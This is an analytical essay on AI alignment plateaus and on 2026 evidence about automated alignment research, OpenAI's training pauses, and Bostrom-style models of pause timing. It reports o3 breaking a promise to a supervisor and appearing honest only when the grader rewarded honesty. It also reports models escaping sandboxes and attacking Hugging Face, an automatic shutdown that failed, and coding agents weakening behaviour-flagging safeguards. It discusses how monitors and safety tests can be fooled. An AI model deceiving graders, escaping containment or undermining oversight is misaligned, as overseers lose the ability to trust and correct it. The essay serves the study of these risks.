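The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then got a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it about the grader's preference. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference.

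| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked very honest when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have recorded a 9% rate and might have judged it fairly trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

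*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, tests its method on three models trained to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party in most cases. The result was weaker for the model trained to please users, which often still leaned towards the grader. The method also picked out a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. But the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often an AI doing a long research project would skew the work to please its grader. The o3 versions tested also hadn't gone through the safety training that released models receive.

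The result still matters for any research that people judge by a test the researcher can see. Suppose a company will accept a new training method if an automated monitor flags fewer than 1% of the resulting model's conversations. An agent that shares the company's purpose will report success when it finds a method that reduces the bad behaviour, but an agent that has learned to satisfy graders will report success with any method that gets below 1%, which might include teaching the model to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't notice.

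A hidden benchmark, like the one in Chen and colleagues' study, removes part of this problem. If a method works on questions the agent has never seen, the agent's reasons for proposing it matter much less. But this check requires questions whose answers can be scored. A written argument that a system is safe is scored by the reader's approval, and an agent can learn a lot about what readers approve of.

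The models that automated researchers produce may also behave well only when they are being tested. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested, though this precaution works only if that awareness can be measured.

### Whether a method still works on a stronger model

During a plateau, people can validate alignment methods only on the systems they have, but the methods are meant for stronger systems that nobody will build until the plateau ends. This is the transfer problem. A lie detector might catch 95% of the lies planted in the current model and then catch very few in its successor, because the successor stores information differently or recognises the detector. Checking the original result more carefully would not reveal this, because the result was correct for the model it was tested on.

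Some methods transfer between existing models, as the gains on models up to 4.7 times larger show, though even those models were small by current standards. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents work directly on two models of 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week, and the agents reduced all ten faults together. Agents can therefore find methods for bigger models, but these agents developed the methods on the models they were trying to fix, which a company at a plateau could not do for its next generation. Wen and colleagues warn that transfer can fail in either direction. Several approaches that mostly failed on their small models might work on more capable ones, and a method found on a large model might rely on abilities that a small one lacks.

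Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the real situation, in which one system aligned a slightly stronger one. They assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

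This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is limited evidence about transfer. The two models were almost equally capable, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for Petri scores, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent check. It could test each attempt on the stronger model and try again, which is reasonable when failure means a bad audit score but much less so when the stronger model is dangerous. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. The o3 experiment gives some reason to worry that they would not, since more reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its grader.

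*Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), the most recent experiment on transfer, tested whether the behaviour of weaker models helps to predict misalignment in stronger ones. AI forecasters predicted whether training a model on a given dataset would make it misaligned. They first predicted without any results from other models, then received a table showing what had happened when weaker models were trained on the same data. The table never included the target model or any model as strong as it.

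The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that turned out badly than to one that turned out well. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The three forecasters scored between 0.57 and 0.64 without the table of results from weaker models, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with it. Results from weaker models therefore help predict results from stronger ones, but the forecasters still ranked about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Another forecasting method, which broke the problem into parts and used no results from weaker models, scored 0.80.

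That level of accuracy would help a company decide which risks to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a much stronger model is safe to train. The experiment's target models already existed, so the researchers could look up what had happened. A company at the end of a plateau would be making forecasts about a model beyond the range of its data.

A plateau does give a company time to measure transfer within that range. The company could develop a method using only its older models, settle every detail, and then apply it once to its strongest existing model. Repeating this across several generations would show how often methods fail on a one-generation step and whether failures become more common as capability rises. It would also give the company a reason to keep the first step after the plateau small, since it would have failure rates only for steps of the size it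 had tested.

### Questions without an answer key

For checkable tasks, experiments can measure how reliable an AI researcher is. Suppose staff check 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be about 5%, so they could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. The calculation assumes that staff recognise the errors they see, that the remaining results come from the same kind of work, and that the agent doesn't behave differently on results it expects people to check.

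The first assumption does not hold for conceptual research, because staff could approve all 300 arguments about future AI systems and learn mainly that the arguments are persuasive. Adding reviewers helps only if at least some of them can recognise mistakes in the arguments.

Good benchmarks do not get around this difficulty, because somebody has to design them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, observes that choosing what to measure is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and groups it with conceptual work when considering what AI systems will be able to automate. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives the example of defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa found plenty of data on how well AI systems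 carry out well-specified technical tasks, but "thin" quantitative evidence on their ability to turn a vague worry into a precise question.

As a partial substitute for an answer key, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and comparing the agents' conclusions with what people eventually established. Using older models would make more solved problems available. The same approach could show which ways of training agents for research produce good judgement on problems outside the training set. It would be slow and the supply of suitable problems is limited, but it would test judgement on questions that had no agreed answer when the model was trained. It cannot test agents on problems about controlling systems more capable than people, because nobody has yet solved one.

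## What laboratory records and the pauses of 2026 show

In the experiments above, researchers chose the problems and usually knew the answers. AI companies also keep records of how agents perform on the work that staff give them. During 2026, OpenAI repeatedly paused parts of its work on its strongest models. Nobody controlled the conditions in either case, so causes are harder to identify, but these pauses are about as close as any leading developer has come to trying a plateau.

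### What OpenAI measured about its own agents

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, double the 23% that OpenAI estimated for March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

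For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task, and counted only tasks whose real outcome it could determine. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks and only 50 have a clear outcome. If the agents succeed at 20 of those 50, the success rate is 40%, however well or badly they did the other 50. Conceptual alignment work would mostly fall among the uncounted tasks.

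OpenAI updated its method for the November figures and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If staff have learned which tasks agents are good at, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. The doubling since March is therefore decent evidence that agents have become more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how fast the agents' ability is growing.

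People were still doing most of the steering. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention at least once, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. By November the evidence was more mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. But staff also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

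There is some outside evidence that this help speeds up capability research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Rundown AI notes that the gains may also not carry over to research with less clear goals, where alignment research most needs them.

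### How long checking took in two cases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a capability score for Claude Fable 5.2 within days of the model's release on 9 November. The UK AI Security Institute took about three months, from July to October, to publish its analysis of a test in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. This difference is what one would expect if capability results are quicker to confirm than alignment results.

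But these cases involve different kinds of question. Epoch ran standard tests and reported a number, while the institute was trying to explain why a model had misbehaved, which involved replaying the scenario under changed conditions. Explaining why Fable 5.2 did so well might have taken Epoch months too, and the institute could presumably have counted the harmful actions of the model it studied in a few days. Publication dates are also a poor measure of checking time, since a tester may get a model before its release, and an investigator may finish long before everyone involved agrees on what to publish. And one quick capability check and one slow alignment check would be easy to find whether or not alignment checks usually take longer.

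Other cases from the same year fit the pattern less well. OpenAI had preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, but it took more than three weeks, until 1 September, to settle this question about capability. Quick scores can also be wrong. OpenAI recommended the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in February, but by July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026). METR staff now describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

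A small backlog formed even in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made more corrections later in the month. The errors came to light almost at once, and nobody had relied on the results for anything dangerous.

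To measure the difference properly, a company would have to log hundreds of results of both kinds, rather than compare two dates from two organisations. For each result, it would need to record when an agent produced it, when somebody first confirmed it independently, and whether the confirmation held up. It could then compare similar results, such as a new training method that raises a coding score and one that lowers a deception score.

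### The pause OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI's first pause followed a security breach. In July, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code), and OpenAI's AI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions.

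The other trigger was the evidence about Astra. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

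In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Headlines about a "two-week pause" understate the stop in one respect, because OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and a significant number of Astra workloads had not resumed.

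Most of the repairs concerned security:

- OpenAI put code written by models into stronger sandboxes and cut more workloads off from the internet.
- It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began using its own models to attack the new boundaries continuously.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involved tools, for any model at or above a certain capability.

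The monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators that use more computing power. The target is to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company's willingness to use that much is better evidence of its seriousness than the announcement itself.

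Some of the monitoring relies on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what a model is doing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI examined each workload and let it resume once it met the new security requirements. It moved safety and alignment work into the hardened environments first, which is how a plateau is supposed to work. The largest run had a more demanding condition. OpenAI would first train and test at smaller scale to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". On paper, this is the kind of gate that ties the next stronger model to validated safety work. But OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how much evidence would be enough, and it would judge the evidence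 itself.

OpenAI also reported that in the week after the 7 August restrictions, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that of every 1,000 chips in use beforehand, about 255 were running Astra-class work and 745 were running other models. Afterwards the numbers were about 104 and 873, so total use fell by only about 2%.

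A hold on the strongest model thus left few chips idle, because researchers found other uses for them. OpenAI wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how developers use the computing power that new controls free up. During a plateau, a company could use the freed chips for alignment experiments or for smaller capability experiments whose lessons it would apply to a stronger model as soon as the hold ended. OpenAI's totals do not separate these two uses.

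OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company had required stronger safeguards first. Evidence of a dangerous capability therefore led OpenAI to slow down, add protections and then continue, whereas a plateau would have held capabilities at that level.

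### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

The second pause began less than three weeks after that release. On 20 September a research model reached an outside service from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

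OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models continued as normal, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI blocked the escape route at two independent layers. It said work would resume once it had validated the repairs and completed more adversarial testing, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to break the defences. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with additional alignment measures.

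OpenAI announced the permanent changes in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now takes place without internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and a separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the figure is OpenAI's own, and in September the company also had an automatic shutdown that should have worked.

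The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company can halt its most valuable training for a week or two, keep its products running, and recover. Before 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that a company under this much competitive pressure would do so. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company could hold a plateau. Both began after something had visibly gone wrong, which makes it easier for managers to justify a stop to staff and investors. A plateau would usually have to begin while models were working well, because they had reached a specified level. It might also last for years, whereas OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and nobody there expected to lose a generation of progress in that time.

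Competitors did not stop at the same time either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, "but neither is stopping". After its own models escaped test environments, Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pause non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Joint action can also bring legal trouble. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

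### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers and mentions no government order, although AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

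Like any hold on release, the delay kept a model from customers but did not limit OpenAI's internal use of it, though a separate pause then in force did. Within two months, OpenAI staff were describing how GPT-6.2 Astra came about. A company that wants time to check alignment results before it builds a stronger model has to hold back the training.

A hold on internal use is more relevant to a plateau, and OpenAI had tried one earlier in the year. It had given a few staff access to a model trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

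This small case is the year's best example of a stop that improved the checking itself, because the company gained new tests from it. But those tests cover failures that staff had already seen. Staff discovered the gap in the old tests by using the model, so a hold that began before anyone had used it would not have revealed the problem.

### What OpenAI had to establish before it restarted

Plateau proposals depend on validation catching up while capability stands still. OpenAI's restart conditions mostly concerned sandboxing and shutdown, which are easier to check than alignment. Engineers can attack a sandbox to see whether anything gets out, patch any hole they find, and attack again. They can also trigger a shutdown and time it. This work gives feedback within hours, so two weeks may well be enough to make real progress on it. Whether a model would try to escape in a situation nobody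 has tested is a much harder question, and work on the sandbox can't answer it.

In the September escape, the model behaved in a way that its reward system already penalised, according to 北京商报. OpenAI responded by starting again with more alignment measures, and it restarted work after 11 days. Adding measures was reasonable, but a new run could behave well because the measures worked, because the escape route had gone, or because the model had not yet met a situation that would lead it to escape. OpenAI would need to tell these explanations apart before it could consider the new measures validated.

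OpenAI seems to accept that the evidence should become more formal. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face. A company that restarts while this is still an aspiration is relying on weaker evidence than a safety case would provide.

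The pauses may have shifted effort towards safety. According to EconoTimes, the time OpenAI researchers spent on safety and alignment, estimated from their contributions, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI connected the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. But more safety researchers with better agents will produce more results that need checking. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, so some of the agents' work on safety systems needs checking too.

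The pauses were also very short compared with the backlog a plateau is meant to clear. At the 20 results a month in the earlier illustration, checkers would get through about nine of the 960 results in two weeks. To learn whether checking catches up, a company would have to count the alignment results awaiting validation at the start of a hold and again some months later, while its agents kept producing new ones. OpenAI's published conditions for restarting did not include such a count.

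## Mathematical models of when to stop and for how long

Supporters of a plateau would hold it until checking catches up, but in the meantime people would keep dying, some from diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure, and other catastrophes would remain possible. A few authors have built models that weigh the fall in AI risk during a hold against these harms. They choose most of their inputs instead of measuring them and leave out nearly all of politics and competition, so the exact waiting times deserve little trust. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to long or short pauses.

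### A simple model of waiting

The model below is a simplification. It follows one person, allows a single launch, and assumes that the launch either goes well or kills everyone. It has three inputs:

- m is the yearly rate at which people die of causes other than AI.
- p is the chance that launching a superintelligence today would kill everyone.
- s is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance.

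After t years of waiting, the person is still alive with probability exp(−mt), and the launch risk has fallen to p × exp(−st). The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is therefore:

exp(−mt) × (1 − p × exp(−st))

Waiting longer makes it less likely that the person lives to see the launch and more likely that the launch goes well. The overall chance peaks at:

t = ln(p(m + s) / m) / s

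If this number is negative, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise the best time is when the risk has fallen to m/(m + s), however high it was at the start.

The table uses m = 0.025, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, and p = 0.5.

| Safety rate s | Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 1.9 years | 1.2% | 94% |
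| 0.5 | 39% | 4.7 years | 4.8% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 8.1 years | 33% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 2% | Launch now | 50% | 50% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching sooner. At a safety rate of s = 2, the launch risk falls to about 1% within two years, so waiting longer would remove almost no risk. At s = 0.02, a year's delay lowers the launch risk by only about one percentage point. The person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which takes about 1.25 points off a 50% chance of surviving, so the loss from waiting exceeds the gain. With a 50% starting risk, the longest optimal wait is a little over nine years, and it occurs when s is about 0.08.

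The speed of safety work, s, affects the chance of surviving more than the exact launch date does. At s = 0.5, launching after two years or ten, instead of the optimal 4.7, lowers that chance from 85% to 78%. Raising s from 0.05 to 0.5 lifts the best achievable chance from 54% to 85% and also shortens the wait. If checking is the bottleneck, s depends on how fast people validate safety results, regardless of how many the AI systems produce. A company would then gain more by speeding up checking than by refining its launch date.

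*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies the same kind of formula to humanity's survival instead of one person's. Here, m is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes human extinction, which is far lower than anyone's yearly chance of dying. With an extinction rate of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the highest launch risk worth accepting is about 1%. With a personal death rate of 2.5% a year, it would be 20%.

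Binder also pointed out that publishing a safety technique can make a catastrophe more likely. A government that fears nuclear attack has a higher m than humanity does. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%, so that it would accept a launch risk of up to about 9%. A new safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 6% would then lead this government to launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

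### Bostrom's pause after AGI arrives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops the personal version in much more detail. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

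Letting the risk fall over time barely changes the formula above. If a 50% risk halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn. He discounts the future by 3% a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble the years they have for a much longer life. With the risk halving every year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years as these are added. With the risk falling by only 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years with discounting, returns to zero with the better quality of life, and rises to 4.4 years with risk aversion. The refinements change the result much more when safety progress is slow, which is when a long plateau would matter most.

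Bostrom's fullest model splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after that. He expects safety work to speed up sharply when Phase 2 begins, because researchers can then study the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. The easiest improvements come first, so progress then slows in four stages. The last column shows how far the risk would fall at these rates if it were 50% when AGI arrives.

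| Stage of the pause | Fall in risk per year | Risk at end of stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Following year | 25% | 26% |
| Following five years | 5%, or 10% in some scenarios | 20%, or 15% |
| Indefinitely after that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause length for eight scenarios, and the table below shows five of them. The percentages at the top are the risk of launching today. In scenarios where AGI is still years away, that risk falls at the rate in the second column before the pause begins.

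| AGI arrives | Fall in risk per year before AGI and in the five-year stage | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Now | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
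| In 20 years | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. These are the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress in reducing risk would slow down, and the simple model shows why they recur. In that model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to m/(m + s), which is about 8% when the risk is falling by 25% a year and 33% when it is falling by 5% a year. A system that starts at 50% has a 26% risk after 1.3 years. That is above the threshold for the faster rate but below the one for the slower rate, so the best time to launch is when progress slows. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year during the five-year stage that follows, the threshold is 19% and the simple model gives a pause of 4.2 years, close to Bostrom's 4.1.

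The pause lengths therefore mostly reflect the stage lengths Bostrom put in. He has an argument for expecting early gains, but he chose the rates for illustration and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The new tests that OpenAI built after its staff had used its long-running model are some evidence for early gains. But a burst of research still has to be validated. If checking is slow enough that risk falls by 10% a year for the whole 6.3 years, with no early burst, the best pause in the simple model for a 50% initial risk becomes the full 6.3 years. The risk at launch is still about 26%.

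Bostrom also asks what would happen if people could bring AGI forward. If AGI would normally arrive in ten years, the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it a year until then, the best plan is to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would still come 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on a year of research with the real system removing much more risk than a year without it. People who want to stop earlier dispute the value of hurrying to build that system.

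His pause also differs from a plateau because he does not separate AGI from superintelligence. In his model, researchers spend the pause studying the system they will eventually launch. At a human-level plateau, they would be studying a weaker system than the one they were worried about, and the early gains would count only to the extent that the results transferred to the stronger system.

### Learning from safety tests

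In the models so far, people know how risky the system is. Bostrom also built a version in which they have to find out by testing it. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The test is crude, because a system with risk r fails it with probability r, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times in five.

Each pass shifts belief towards the safer levels. The new probability of each level is its old probability multiplied by its chance of passing, scaled so that the probabilities of all the levels add up to 100%.

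| Risk level | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 34.8% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 14.3% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Average risk | 50% | 20% | 12% |

One failure would have moved the average the other way, to about 80%. These figures ignore safety work between tests. In Bostrom's model, a test happens each time safety work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. At his rates, the tests come after roughly two, seven and 20 months.

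With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date, and testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. If AGI is available now and the five-year stage brings 5% a year, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If that stage brings 10% a year, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results let people launch earlier. Both changes are improvements by the model's standard.

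The model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. If systems at the four highest risk levels instead recognised every test and always passed, the average risk after one pass would be 51%, slightly higher than before the test, because only the safer systems would ever fail. If these high-risk systems recognised a test only half the time, the average would fall to 40% after one pass and 32% after two. The tests would still be useful, but anyone who trusted the original calculation would think the system much safer than it was. The o3 experiment, in which o3's honesty depended on what it believed about its grader, suggests that this is a practical worry.

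The calculation also treats each test as independent, though a company that ran much the same test twice would learn little from the second. Bostrom accepts that his tests can usually separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He adds that testing has value only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

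### Whose survival counts

Bostrom explicitly counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Under this view, human extinction is bad because about eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and the loss of every later generation does not make it worse. This explains why the best policies in his models carry risks that many readers find shocking, such as the 20.6% above.

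In the simple model, if m is the 0.1% yearly extinction rate from Binder's example instead of the 2.5% personal death rate, the best waits in the first table become about 3.5, 11, 65 and 118 years. The two rates give the most different answers when safety work has nearly stalled. Someone who cares only about living as long as possible should then launch at once, even at a 50% risk, while someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait more than a century. Proposals to extend a pause indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved make sense only on something like the second view.

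Most people probably hold neither view purely. A reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. This is a serious challenge to any claim that a short wait follows from ordinary people's interests. The same reader found that one entry in Bostrom's table of waiting times should be about 31.4 years instead of 14.3, but this error does not affect Bostrom's argument.

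Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the calculation omits things people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Kulveit also objected to the surgery comparison, because a utilitarian planner decides on the operation without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one reasonable part of a larger moral outlook would imply, and was not defending the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered view. He also distinguished who should decide from what the consequences would be, since a patient has the final say but a doctor can still set out the odds.

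Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the outlook to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have staked humanity's future on very slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and that his earlier papers had examined the opposite, impersonal view. Habryka accepted that governments favour the living, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He seems right, since almost any politician would regard the end of humanity as a disaster beyond the deaths of those then living. Even modest concern of that kind lengthens the wait considerably.

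The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's distinction between working out the odds and deciding who should choose is a partial answer. But his paper states its surgery comparison without conditions, and a policymaker who read only the summary could easily take it as advice.

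Even if only people now alive count, other medical advances might extend their lives without superintelligence, in which case waiting would do less harm. Bostrom models this. If death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, and people discounted the future by only 1.5% a year, the best pause for a 50% risk with AGI available now would rise from 1.3 years to 14.9. But he gives no probability that such an advance will happen. In reply to readers, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and added that AI short of superintelligence might help to produce it, which he takes as another reason to pause late.

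The best wait also varies between people, which the averages don't show. In the simple model, with a 50% risk and s = 0.5, it is 2.2 years for somebody with ten years left to live and 5.5 years for somebody with 60. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off also favors launching earlier. This assumes that they would receive the benefits, which several readers doubted because access to life-extending medicine might depend on wealth or nationality.

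### How a badly run pause can do harm

In the models, choosing a date is enough to make it happen. Bostrom is careful to say that nobody has such control, and that an attempt to pause could leave the world worse off than no attempt. Among the dangers he lists are these:

- A pause comes too early and looks pointless, so people are less willing to stop later, when it would help.
- Regulation produces paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the serious risks.
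- Work moves to less careful developers or less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI development towards the military, with less outside scrutiny.
- Countries cheat on an international agreement, or accuse one another of cheating, and the dispute leads to conflict.
- The machinery for enforcing the pause gives a government dangerous powers.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever receives the benefits.

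He also worries about an overhang of chips and algorithms. One reader replied that several of these items describe a pause that failed, and that a failed pause does not show that racing ahead would be safer. This is fair, but the decision should still account for the chance of failure. In the simple model, with a 50% risk and s = 0.5, the best wait would fall from 4.7 years to 3.4 if a pause doubled the yearly death rate, for example by provoking a war.

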